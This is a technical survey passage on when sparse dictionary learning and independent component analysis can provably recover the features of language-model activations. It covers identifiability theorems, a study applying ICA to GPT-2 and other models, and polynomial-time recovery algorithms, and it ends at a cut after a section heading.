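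The number of atoms in the true dictionary is usually unknown, so anyone training a sparse autoencoder has to guess it. Under Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions, no dictionary with fewer than n atoms fits the data, and one with more than n still contains some of the true atoms if the surplus is small enough. Each surplus atom lowers the guaranteed number by r − 1. In the circular arrangement r is 40, so a dictionary with 10 atoms too many is certain to contain at least 3,706 of the 4,096 true ones, but with 106 too many it may contain none. In the grid r is 2, and a dictionary of 5,000 atoms is certain to contain at least 3,192 true ones. The guarantee is much stronger when each atom occurs in few combinations, but a common feature of language would probably occur in many.

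Garfinkle and Hillar also allow errors. If the rival dictionary reproduces every activation to within ε, and ε is small enough, its atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε. The constant depends on the angles between the subspaces and can be very large if some subspaces nearly coincide. ε must be small because a dictionary that merges two features can otherwise fit within the allowed error. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular, of unit length, and occur one at a time. A single atom halfway between two of them, ½(a₁ + a₂), reproduces both to within 0.71, so a dictionary that replaces the two with this atom is allowed once ε reaches 0.71.

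Another of their theorems covers dictionaries that minimise the average number of active atoms instead of setting a fixed limit for every activation. The conclusions are the same, but the theorem requires more samples. This objective is closer to an L1 penalty because it lets some activations use more atoms than others, but it still counts nonzero coefficients rather than measuring their sizes.

In principle, a researcher can also use the results to test a learned dictionary, by treating it and its codes as the true ones and checking whether they satisfy the theorem's conditions. If they do, every other solution of comparable accuracy is close to the learned one. But the check involves the spark-like condition and, in general, exponentially many comparisons between subspaces, so nobody could carry it out at the scale of a language model.

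### Dictionaries without superposition

Identifying the dictionary takes far less data when the atoms are linearly independent, and so do not outnumber the dimensions. Cohen and Gillis analysed this case using hyperplanes, each spanned by all the atoms but one, instead of k-dimensional subspaces. There are only n of these hyperplanes, and together they determine the atoms, because each atom lies on the line where the n − 1 hyperplanes containing it meet.

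For example, if a dictionary has three atoms and two are active at a time, every activation lies on one of three planes. Suppose four activations lie on one of these planes, with no two of them parallel. Any other dictionary that fits the data also has three planes, which must cover all four activations. A plane other than the true one can contain at most one of them, because any two determine the true plane. Three such planes would cover at most three activations, so the other dictionary must include the true plane. By the same argument, three more activations on the second plane, away from the first, fix the second plane, and two more fix the third. Nine activations, arranged 4 + 3 + 2, therefore determine the dictionary.

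Nine activations, three on each of three planes, may not determine the dictionary. Cohen and Gillis constructed such a set that two different dictionaries both explain. Their example refutes a theorem by Georgiev and colleagues that three activations per plane are enough. However, it requires a special alignment that random points on the planes would almost never have.

In general, each activation has at least n − k zero coefficients and so lies on at least n − k of the rival's hyperplanes. The same counting argument shows that a hyperplane belongs to every possible dictionary if it contains

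⌊n(n − 2)/(n − k)⌋ + 1

activations, any n − 1 of which are linearly independent. The total number of activations is of the order of n³/(n − k)². When only one coefficient in each code is zero, this grows as the cube of n, and Cohen and Gillis constructed ambiguous datasets of nearly that size. When a fixed proportion of the coefficients is zero, it grows only in proportion to n. For 768 atoms in 768 dimensions with a tenth of the coefficients zero, about 76,000 evenly spread activations can meet the condition. The formula (k + 1)·C(n,k) would give about 10¹¹⁰.

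Very sparse codes can make the theorem's condition impossible to meet, because activations with few active atoms are more often linearly dependent. With 40 of 768 atoms active, the theorem requires 809 activations on each hyperplane, any 767 of them linearly independent. Each of the hyperplane's 767 atoms can therefore be inactive in at most 766 of the 809 activations, so it must be active in at least 43. This requires at least 43 × 767 = 32,981 active entries in total, but 809 activations with 40 active atoms each have only 32,360, so no dataset can meet the condition at these sizes.

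A different approach does better with sparse data. Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, drop the fixed limit on active atoms. Among all the dictionaries that reproduce the activations, they choose the one with the smallest volume |det A|, subject to a limit of 1 on the sum of each atom's absolute coefficients over the whole dataset. The true dictionary is the only solution, up to order and scale, if the codes satisfy a geometric condition. Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, who extend the method to systems that change over time, give an equivalent form that is easier to read. Scale the true coefficients so that each atom's absolute values sum to exactly 1, and let zᵢ be the scaled code of activation i. Then every vector w of unit length must satisfy

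Σᵢ |w · zᵢ| ≥ 1,

with equality only when w has a single nonzero entry. In other words, blending the coefficients of several atoms must always increase the total. If two atoms never occur together, blending them equally raises it to √2. If they always occur together with equal scaled coefficients, subtracting one from the other brings it down to 0, and the condition fails.

Sun and Huang give a short proof in *Improved Identifiability and Sample Complexity Analysis of Complete Dictionary Learning*. The codes of a rival dictionary are Wzᵢ for some invertible matrix W. Because of the limit on the coefficients, each row w of W satisfies Σᵢ |w · zᵢ| ≤ 1, so by the condition w has length at most 1. Since this holds for every row, |det W| ≤ 1. The rival dictionary, AW⁻¹, has volume |det A|/|det W|, which is at least the volume of A. The volumes are equal only if each row of W has a single nonzero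 entry, 1 or −1, in which case W only reorders atoms and flips signs.

When each atom is active independently at random, with normally distributed coefficients, Hu and Huang's method needs on the order of n log n activations for n atoms. For 768 atoms, n log n is about 5,100, but the constant factor grows as the codes become sparser and each atom appears less often. The method also allows some activations that are not sparse at all, unlike the theorems with a strict limit of k active atoms. However, checking whether given codes meet the geometric condition is NP-hard.

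Neither argument carries over to superposition. When atoms outnumber dimensions, all the atoms but one generally still span the whole space, so every activation lies on every "hyperplane" and Cohen and Gillis's count excludes nothing. The volume proof requires a rival's codes to be a fixed linear function of the true ones, which fails once an activation has many exact codes. *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) proposes an overcomplete version, but its central condition is too strong to be useful. Among other things, the points (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, −1, 0, …, 0) must both be sums of the scaled codes with weights between −1 and 1. The first coordinate reaches 1 only if each weight has size 1 and the same sign as the first atom's coefficient, wherever that coefficient is nonzero. If an activation used the first two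 atoms, the first point would require their coefficients to have the same sign and the second would require opposite signs, so these atoms can never be active together. The same holds for every other pair, so the condition allows only data with one active atom per activation, for which n activations were already enough.

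## Recovering independent sources, including more sources than dimensions

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from the same equation as dictionary learning, x = Az, but assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent, which means that knowing some of them gives no information about the others. It does not require them to be sparse. Engineers use ICA, for example, to separate the voices of several speakers when each of several microphones has recorded a different weighted sum of them. In ICA, the coefficients are called sources and A the mixing matrix. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) remark that ICA differs from a probabilistic version of dictionary learning only in that dictionary learning allows noise and more atoms than dimensions.

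Independence can identify the original atoms in some cases where sparsity cannot. When every picture contains both a cat and a car, for example, counting nonzero coefficients does not distinguish the atoms "cat" and "car" from the mixtures "cat + car" and "cat − car". But if the amounts of cat and car vary independently, the amounts of the two mixtures usually do not, so ICA can pick out the original atoms. ICA cannot do this when both amounts have a Gaussian distribution.

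### Why two Gaussian sources cannot be separated

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin and looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the sources by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new variables have the same joint density as the old ones, and they are again independent Gaussians. The activation z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ equals

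u₁(a₁ + a₂)/√2 + u₂(a₂ − a₁)/√2,

so the mixed atoms with sources u₁ and u₂ produce exactly the same distribution of activations as the original atoms. Any other angle works equally well, and no amount of data can show which pair of atoms is the right one.

Other distributions do not have this symmetry. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent fair coin flips with values 1 and −1. The pair (z₁, z₂) then lies on one of the four corners of a square, and the rotation moves these corners onto the axes. If u₁ is √2, both coins came up 1 and u₂ must be 0. If u₁ is 0, the coins differ and u₂ is √2 or −√2. The rotated variables are uncorrelated but dependent, so they cannot be the sources.

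Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariances. In 768 dimensions there are 295,296 variances and covariances, but a square mixing matrix has 589,824 entries. ICA algorithms usually begin by whitening the data, a linear change of coordinates that makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. This uses all the information in the covariances and leaves a rotation, possibly with a reflection, that only the non-Gaussian shape of the data can determine.

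### The theorems for as many sources as dimensions

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, from the 1950s, concerns two weighted sums of the same independent variables. If the two sums are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both is Gaussian.

In 1994 Comon used this to settle the square case, where there are as many sources as dimensions and A is invertible. He proved that the data determine A, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

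To see why, suppose another matrix B with independent sources r fits the same data. Then r = Cz with C = B⁻¹A, so each source in r is a weighted sum of the true ones, and any two of these sums are independent. By the theorem, a non-Gaussian source can have a nonzero weight in only one sum, so its column of C has a single nonzero entry. If every source is non-Gaussian, C only reorders and rescales the sources. The same is true if exactly one source is Gaussian. The theorem allows that source to appear in two sums, but they would share no other source, so they would be correlated and not independent. A second Gaussian source could cancel this correlation, as in the rotation above.

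Sparse features easily meet the condition, because a variable that is exactly 0 on 99% of inputs is far from Gaussian. They also meet a stronger condition that makes ICA robust to Gaussian noise. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, calls a source Gaussian-free if it cannot be written as some variable plus independent Gaussian noise. He proves that when the columns of A are linearly independent, Gaussian-free sources remain identifiable even if the data contain added Gaussian noise with arbitrary covariances. Any feature that is exactly 0 with positive probability is Gaussian-free, because a variable with Gaussian noise added takes any single value with probability 0.

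### Finding the columns with cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. For a variable z with mean 0, the fourth is

κ₄(z) = E[z⁴] − 3(E[z²])²,

where E stands for the average. Three properties make cumulants useful here. The cumulants of a sum of independent variables are the sums of their cumulants. Multiplying a variable by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by c⁴. And for a Gaussian variable, every cumulant above the second is 0.

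Now project the activations onto a direction w. The result is w·x = Σⱼ (w·aⱼ)zⱼ, so by the first two properties

κ₄(w·x) = Σⱼ κ₄(zⱼ)(w·aⱼ)⁴.

With enough data, a researcher can measure the left side for every w. The right side is a sum of fourth powers, one for each column of A.

In two dimensions, whitening makes the columns perpendicular, with length 1. If both sources have a fourth cumulant of 1 and w is at an angle θ to the first column, the formula gives cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ. This is 1 when w points along either column and falls to ½ halfway between them, so the fourth cumulant peaks at the columns. The variance is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 at every angle. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the peaks by the central limit theorem. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian projections contain a single source.

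The effect is weaker in superposition but still large. Excess kurtosis, the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 0 for a Gaussian. If each of the running example's 4,096 features is active independently with probability 40/4,096 and has normally distributed coefficients, each feature has an excess kurtosis of about 304. If the atoms are also random, projecting the activations onto one of them lowers this to about 7.7, because thousands of other features overlap slightly with that direction. Projecting onto a random direction gives about 0.2, which is nearly Gaussian.

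Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, write the fourth cumulant of the whole vector x as a symmetric table with four indices:

κ₄(x) = Σⱼ κ₄(zⱼ) aⱼ ⊗ aⱼ ⊗ aⱼ ⊗ aⱼ.

The entry at position (p, q, r, s) of the last factor is the product of entries p, q, r and s of aⱼ. The covariance matrix is a similar sum of the two-index tables aⱼaⱼᵀ, but a matrix can be split into such terms in many ways, because rotating the terms leaves the sum unchanged. A four-index table usually has only one decomposition if it has few enough terms. For generic columns (all but a set of probability zero), a result that Wang and Seigal cite puts the limit just below (d + 3)(d + 2)(d + 1)/24 terms. That is about 19 million for 768 dimensions, so fourth cumulants can identify far more columns than there are dimensions. The practical difficulty is the table's size, since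 it has 14.6 billion distinct entries at this width.

Cumulants also show how far one can relax independence. If the sources are independent, every entry of their cumulant table that involves two different sources is 0. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that in the square case a smaller set of zeros is enough. It assumes only pairwise mean independence, meaning that knowing one source does not change the average value of any other. Sources that become large at the same times, but with independent random signs, satisfy this even though they are dependent. Under this assumption, the mixing matrix is identifiable if the sources are general enough, for instance if their fourth cumulants (at unit variance) are all different. If mean independence fails for even one ordered pair of sources, a cumulant of any single order generically no longer determines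 the matrix.

Relaxing independence to mean independence has limited benefit for features with nonnegative coefficients. If a "Paris" feature tends to be active when a "France" feature is, the average value of "Paris" is higher when "France" is active, so mean independence fails. Related features often occur together in text, so independence is a demanding assumption for a language model.

### More sources than dimensions

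Comon's theorem does not cover superposition, because an overcomplete A has no inverse. Eriksson and Koivunen extended it to this case in 2004. When no source is Gaussian, the data determine the mixing matrix if and only if no two of its columns are parallel. This holds for any number of sources, even in two dimensions. The matrix's spark only has to exceed 2, whereas sparse dictionary learning with k active atoms required it to exceed 2k.

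An example with three sources in two dimensions shows where the extra information comes from. Let the columns be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, m), and suppose a researcher knows everything except m and the distributions of the sources. The covariance of the two coordinates is m times the variance of the third source, so a large m with a small variance looks the same as a small m with a large variance. The fourth cumulant of w·x contains the term

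κ₄(z₃)(w₁ + m w₂)⁴.

Expanding it gives 4κ₄(z₃)m as the coefficient of w₁³w₂ and 6κ₄(z₃)m² as the coefficient of w₁²w₂². The other two sources do not affect these coefficients. Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives 1.5m, which determines m and therefore the column.

Recovering many sources in few dimensions this way takes cumulants of very high order. In two dimensions, a cumulant of order D supplies only D + 1 numbers, while ten columns and their weights have 20 unknowns, so a single cumulant would need to be of order 19 or more. Averages of 19th powers depend almost entirely on a few extreme data points, so they can't be estimated reliably in practice. In *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, Eriksson (2004) finds it striking that two sensors suffice in theory and asks what the practical limits are. He links these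 limits to how quickly sums of many sources become nearly Gaussian.

### One Gaussian source

If the third source in the example is Gaussian, its fourth cumulant is 0 and so are all its higher ones. Only the covariance is left, and it does not determine m. Wang and Seigal turn this into an explicit counterexample. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent sources with an exponential distribution, let g₁ and g₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and consider the data

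x₁ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂,  x₂ = e₂ + 2g₂.

One explanation has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with sources e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₂. These sources are independent because g₁ + g₂ and g₂ − g₁ are a rotated pair of Gaussians. Another explanation has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), with sources e₁ + g₁, e₂ and g₂. Both have three independent sources, only the last of which is Gaussian, and both give exactly the same data. The third column can change from (1, 1) to (1, 2) because Gaussian noise moves from the second source to the first.

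Their general criterion describes when such an exchange is possible. Assume that no two columns of A are parallel. Then A is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, …, aₙaₙᵀ equals bbᵀ for a vector b that is not parallel to one of the columns. Matrices of the form bbᵀ have rank one, so the criterion asks whether the columns' own rank-one matrices combine into a new one. In the counterexample they do. With b = (1, 2),

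bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

Both sides are the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4).

ICA relies on higher cumulants, but the criterion involves only products of two column entries because the higher cumulants already fix the columns of the non-Gaussian sources. The Gaussian source affects only the covariance matrix, a weighted sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ with unknown weights. If bbᵀ is also such a sum, b can replace the Gaussian source's column, and adding Gaussian noise to the other sources or removing it from them compensates for the change in covariance.

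For a generic matrix, Wang and Seigal reduce the criterion to a count. The matrix is identifiable if

n ≤ d(d − 1)/2,

and not identifiable if n exceeds this by more than 1. (At exactly one above the limit, the answer depends on d, and two very small cases, 2-by-2 and 3-by-4, are identifiable despite exceeding the limit.) The limit comes from comparing dimensions. Symmetric d-by-d matrices form a space of dimension d(d + 1)/2, and the rank-one matrices bbᵀ form a d-dimensional surface in it. Once the n matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ span more than d(d + 1)/2 − d = d(d − 1)/2 dimensions, their span is large enough to meet the surface in additional places.

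With 768 dimensions, the limit is 294,528 sources, and a generic matrix with even one more is not identifiable. The running example has 4,096 sources, well within the limit. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) describes an algorithm with a similar limit. It recovers the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ instead of the columns and requires these matrices to be linearly independent, so it can handle at most d(d + 1)/2 sources, or 295,296 here.

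Exceeding the limit would barely affect the search for features, because only the Gaussian source's column becomes ambiguous. Wang and Seigal quote an older theorem that the columns of the non-Gaussian sources stay unique regardless of the number of Gaussian sources. Any exchange like the one in the counterexample must also remove Gaussian noise from at least one non-Gaussian source. If it only added noise to them, aₙaₙᵀ would be a sum of bbᵀ and positive multiples of the other matrices, which is impossible because that sum has rank greater than one and aₙaₙᵀ has rank one. A feature that is exactly 0 on most inputs contains no Gaussian noise to remove.

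### Recovering the values of the sources

In the square case, finding the mixing matrix A also gives the sources, because z = A⁻¹x. Wang and Seigal point out that with more sources than dimensions, one may still recover A but not the sources. In the running example, ICA could in principle recover all 4,096 directions without determining which of them are active on a given input.

Eriksson asks separately whether the data determine the mixing matrix, the values of the sources, or the distributions of the sources. When there are more sources than dimensions, independence alone never determines the values, but the data can still determine the distributions, which show how often and how strongly each feature is active. One sufficient set of conditions is that the sources are non-Gaussian with finite variance, that their characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of their distributions)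 are never 0, and that there are at most d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 of them, except when the columns of the mixing matrix are specially aligned. For 768 dimensions this allows about 76 million sources. A feature that is off more than half the time always meets the condition on characteristic functions, because the "off" part contributes a constant greater than ½ and the rest is too small to cancel it. If we know the distributions, we can at least calculate which codes are most probable for an activation.

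Sparsity makes it possible to recover the feature values themselves, because by the spark theorem each activation has only one k-sparse code if the spark of A exceeds 2k. Independence sets no strict limit on how many features are active at once, but a number far above the average is very unlikely. If each of 4,096 features is active with probability 40/4,096, the number active at once averages 40 with a standard deviation of about 6. A generic dictionary in 768 dimensions has unique codes up to k = 384, which is more than 50 standard deviations above the average. One could therefore use independence to identify the dictionary and sparse coding to find the codes, at least approximately if the activations are noisy.

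The independence assumption also replaces the richness condition of the dictionary theorems, but it is no more realistic, because it implies that even nonsensical combinations of features sometimes occur.

### Why the mixture has to be linear

The sources cannot be identified if the data can be an arbitrary nonlinear function of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Darmois published in 1952, which works for any two observed variables. If the variables are people's height and weight, for example, it replaces each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and the percentile together determine weight, so they count as two independent sources of the data.

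The same construction works after any initial transformation. One could start from height plus weight, or from a complicated function of both, and construct a second variable that is independent of it. Independence alone therefore cannot determine which starting point is correct. Requiring non-Gaussian sources does not help, because one can freely reshape each variable's distribution. Additional information can make nonlinearly mixed sources identifiable, such as the order of observations in a time series or, in some settings, the labels used to train a classifier.

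### ICA on embeddings and activations

Researchers have used ICA for some time to find interpretable directions in language data. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied it to 300-dimensional word embeddings. The resulting axes had meanings such as "italian", "cars", "japanese" and "film", and each word could be described by a few of them. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave less clear patterns.

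ICA long had a poor reputation as a method for analyzing language model activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that early comparisons, including the one by Cunningham and colleagues, found no gain in interpretability over sparse autoencoders. It says classical ICA may not suit activations because there are probably more features than dimensions and the features may not be independent.

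Liu and Han (*ICA Lens*, 2026) argue that the software was part of the problem. They applied FastICA, a standard algorithm that whitens the data and then searches for the least Gaussian directions, to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. On GPT-2's raw activations, only 2 of 12 layers passed the usual convergence test. When they scaled every activation to length 1 and also accepted layers where 95% of the components had converged, 10 layers passed.

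Annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partially supported. The labels included "gaming language" and "scientific research, citation". In SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, small sets of ICA components predicted properties of a text about as well as small sets of SAE latents.

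Liu and Han also measured how Gaussian different directions are. Excess kurtosis was near 0 for random directions, clearly higher for the directions of public SAEs, and highest for ICA components. The first two results match the calculation for the running example, where random directions are nearly Gaussian and true atoms are not. ICA optimises for non-Gaussianity, so the third result is not evidence that its components are true features.

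ICA and SAE directions agree only in part, though they should agree if both methods recovered the model's features. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity. Among the audited components, the median of these similarities was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three models, and the values ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.75. In GPT-2 small, a random direction would reach only about 0.15 with the best of 30,000 random atoms, so the two methods find related structure. But a cosine of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, which is too large for two estimates of the same feature.

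Superposition alone could produce this disagreement. FastICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, and whitening forces them to be uncorrelated. If 4,096 features share 768 dimensions, no set of 768 components can include them all, and Comon's theorem no longer guarantees that any component matches a feature. Some components may blend several features. For example, in one sentence about a bank, ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents mostly peaked at single words. Liu and Han attribute the narrower peaks to the sparsity penalty in SAE training, which is also plausible. Overcomplete ICA, which they list as a next step, could help decide between these explanations.

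## Algorithms that provably find the dictionary in polynomial time

Hillar and Sommer's theorem guarantees that rich enough data determine the dictionary, but it gives no practical way to find it. Trying every dictionary on a fine grid would work in principle, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A practical algorithm has to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

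There is probably no polynomial-time algorithm that finds the dictionary for arbitrary data. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proved that finding the dictionary with the sparsest codes is NP-hard, even without superposition. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the activations and Z the matrix whose columns are their codes, so that X = AZ for a dictionary A. If A is square and invertible, then Z = A⁻¹X, and the task is to find an invertible matrix B for which BX has as few nonzero entries as possible. Computer scientists already knew that this problem is NP-hard, even when every entry of X is 0 or 1. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee coming within a factor of (log d)^c of the smallest number of nonzero entries, for any fixed c. *Computational Intractability of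 Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) gave another proof of NP-hardness. It also proposed practical algorithms, but guaranteed only that they converge to stationary points of the objective, which need not be its minimum.

These proofs concern the worst case, and the dictionary may be much easier to find when the codes are chosen at random. Sparse coding can find the codes from a known dictionary, and least squares can find the dictionary from known codes, but here both are unknown. Popular methods such as K-SVD and the method of optimal directions start from a guess and alternate between the two steps, but a bad guess leads to bad codes, which lead to another bad dictionary. The algorithms with guarantees mostly avoid this by extracting some information about the codes before estimating the dictionary.

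### Sparse rows in the data matrix

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave the first efficient algorithm proven to recover a square, invertible dictionary. They worked with the rows of Z instead of its columns. Each row lists one atom's coefficients across all the activations. Because A is invertible, every row of Z is a weighted sum of the rows of X, so one can search for the rows of Z without knowing A.

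The rows of Z can be identified by their sparsity. Suppose five pictures contain cats in the amounts (3, 0, 2, 0, 0) and cars in the amounts (0, 2, 0, 0, 1). Each row has two nonzero entries, but any mixture of the two has four. Spielman and colleagues proved that if each atom is active independently at random, with symmetric values, and there are on the order of n log n activations, then the sparsest weighted sums of the rows of X are almost certainly the rows of Z.

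Searching for the sparsest sum directly is hard, so Spielman and colleagues minimise the sum of absolute values of wᵀX, which is a linear program and therefore fast to solve. They rule out w = 0 by taking one activation r and requiring w · r = 1, and this choice of constraint makes the method work. It means that the weights on the rows of Z must have a dot product of 1 with the code of r. Putting all the weight on the atom with the largest coefficient in r usually gives the smallest sum, and the solution is then that atom's row. Other activations yield the other rows. If all coefficients have the same size, no single atom has the largest one, so they use the sum of two activations, in which a shared atom's coefficient can be twice as large.

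The method fails when too many atoms are active. For coefficients of 1 and −1, a single row adds about k/n to the objective per activation, because its atom is active that often. Spreading the weight over all the atoms in r adds about 1/√n, because their contributions partly cancel. The single row therefore gives the smaller objective only while k is below roughly √n. Spielman and colleagues proved that the algorithm succeeds up to the order of √n active atoms, given about n² log² n activations, and that it almost always fails beyond the order of √(n log n). According to Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, Sun and colleagues later found a method for square dictionaries that allows k proportional to d, but its guarantee requires far more than d⁸ activations, and d⁸ is about 10²³ for 768 dimensions.

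### Grouping the activations that share an atom

With superposition, A has no inverse and the rows of Z are no longer weighted sums of the rows of X. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, instead compare activations with each other. The inner product of two activations x and x′ is

x · x′ = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ),

where i runs over the support of x and j over the support of x′. If the supports have no atom in common, every term contains a small cosine, and random signs make the terms largely cancel. If they share one atom, and the nonzero coefficients are 1 or −1, that atom alone contributes 1 or −1. The algorithm uses this difference in four steps:

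1. Connect two activations if the absolute value of their inner product exceeds ½.
2. Pick a connected pair u and v. For every other activation w, count the activations connected to all three.
3. Put w in the same cluster as u and v if this count is high. Repeat for many pairs, and discard clusters that merge several atoms.
4. Estimate each atom from the activations in its cluster.

The second step is necessary because each activation belongs to k clusters at once, so two neighbours of an activation may share different atoms with it. For example, take ten objects with perpendicular atoms and one picture for each pair of objects, 45 in all, with every coefficient equal to 1. The pictures "cat and car", "cat and dog" and "car and dog" are connected to each other although no object appears in all three, and they have no common neighbours. The pictures "cat and car", "cat and dog" and "cat and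 tree" have six common neighbours, which are the remaining pictures with a cat. If u is "cat and car" and v is "cat and dog", every other picture with a cat has a count of six, and every picture without one has a count of at most two. A threshold of four therefore picks out exactly the nine cat pictures.

Their average is the cat atom plus a ninth of each of the others, which has a cosine of 0.95 with the cat atom. Arora, Ge and Moitra remove this error by assuming that the coefficients have mean zero. Within a cluster, the sign of the inner product shows whether two activations use the shared atom with the same sign, as long as they share no other atom. Averaging only the activations with the same sign makes the other atoms cancel as the data grow, leaving only the shared atom. Another estimate is the direction of greatest variance in the cluster. This also works when the coefficients do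 not average to zero, but it leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

The algorithm needs supports random enough that any three atoms occur together at most a constant factor more often than they would by chance. It does not need every combination of atoms to occur. The number of activations needed then grows roughly as nk² log n. Ignoring constants, this is about 55 million for the sizes in the running example, compared with 10⁹⁸ for the combinatorial theorem.

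### Twenty-eight active atoms or forty

The guarantee holds for k up to about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 768 dimensions, √d is about 28, but the running example has 40 active atoms. With random atoms and coefficients of 1 or −1, the interference between two activations has a standard deviation of 40/√768, or 1.44, which is larger than the contribution of 1 from a shared atom. About 73% of pairs with no atoms in common would pass the threshold of ½, against 78% of pairs that share one atom, so the graph would be almost useless for identifying pairs that share an atom.

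Even 28 is far too optimistic at this size. With five active atoms, about 0.6% of unrelated pairs pass the threshold, but only about 0.6% of all pairs share an atom, so roughly half the connections would be false. The logarithmic factors in the theorem account for this. Its limit is a small constant times 1/(μ log d), where μ is the coherence. For the random dictionary of the running example, 1/(μ log d) is already below 1, so the theorem, which describes how the method behaves as dictionaries grow, guarantees nothing for a layer of this width.

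Agarwal and colleagues independently found a similar method and used alternating minimisation to refine its result. According to Arora, Ge and Moitra, the Agarwal guarantee holds only up to d^(1/4) or d^(1/6) active atoms, about five or three for 768 dimensions. Sparse coding with a known dictionary works even when the number of active atoms, k, is nearly proportional to d, so the next question was whether dictionary learning could work at that k too.

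Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues (2014), in *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning*, compared coordinates instead of activations. When a feature is on, all the coordinates in which its atom has large entries tend to rise together. The effect on any one coordinate is too small to distinguish from noise, but the sum over a small set of coordinates can reveal it. Their algorithm tries every set of a certain small size, which takes quasipolynomial time, with an exponent that grows like a power of log d. They assume that each atom has a limited number of large entries and that different atoms have them mostly in different places. They consider this reasonable for images, but it is a strange assumption for a network's activations, because a change of coordinates can make it false without changing what the network computes.

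Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, used averages of high powers, much as independent component analysis uses the fourth cumulant. For a suitable even number D, and with coefficients scaled so that the average of zⱼ^D is 1, the average of (w · x)^D is close to

Σⱼ (w · aⱼ)^D,

provided that atoms seldom have large coefficients together and that the signs of the coefficients are random. The remaining error can create many false peaks, so simply climbing from a random w may end far from any atom. Barak and colleagues replace the climb with a sequence of increasingly large convex problems, known as the sum-of-squares hierarchy. They do not need the atoms to have small cosines. In exchange, they recover each atom only to within a fixed accuracy, and they describe the algorithm as efficient only in the theoretical sense.

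Novikov and White's algorithm, SPORADIC, again uses inner products between activations but does not rely on any single one. For a given activation x, it computes the covariance of all the others, weighting each activation x′ by (x · x′)². Activations that share atoms with x get slightly more weight on average, which increases the variance in the directions of those atoms. Once the algorithm removes the part that resembles the ordinary covariance, the k leading directions approximately span the subspace of the atoms in x. Intersecting the subspaces of several activations isolates single atoms, as in the proof of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. The algorithm uses these rough atoms to find the supports and signs, and averaging then gives estimates that become arbitrarily accurate with enough data.

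| Method | Assumptions about the codes | Assumptions about the dictionary | Active atoms, up to constants and logarithms | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | random supports; values of ±1 for the initial estimate | low coherence | d^(1/4) or d^(1/6) | polynomial |
| Overlap graph | nearly independent supports, values with mean zero | low coherence | √d | polynomial |
| Sets of coordinates | independent supports, positive values allowed | few large entries per atom, little overlap | d | quasipolynomial |
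| Sum of squares | atoms seldom large together, random signs | atoms at most a constant multiple of dimensions | d^(1−δ) for any fixed δ > 0 | polynomial, fixed accuracy |
| Sum of squares | the same | the same | a small constant times d | quasipolynomial, fixed accuracy |
| SPORADIC | uniformly random supports, symmetric values | restricted isometry, nearly uniform spread of atoms | d | polynomial |

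SPORADIC is the most encouraging of these algorithms for activations with 40 active atoms, but its theorem does not cover the running example either. One condition is that nk log⁴d/d² be small, and here it is about 540. Data is a lesser problem. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires about 1.2 billion activations, fewer than the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used.

### When only a few supports are random

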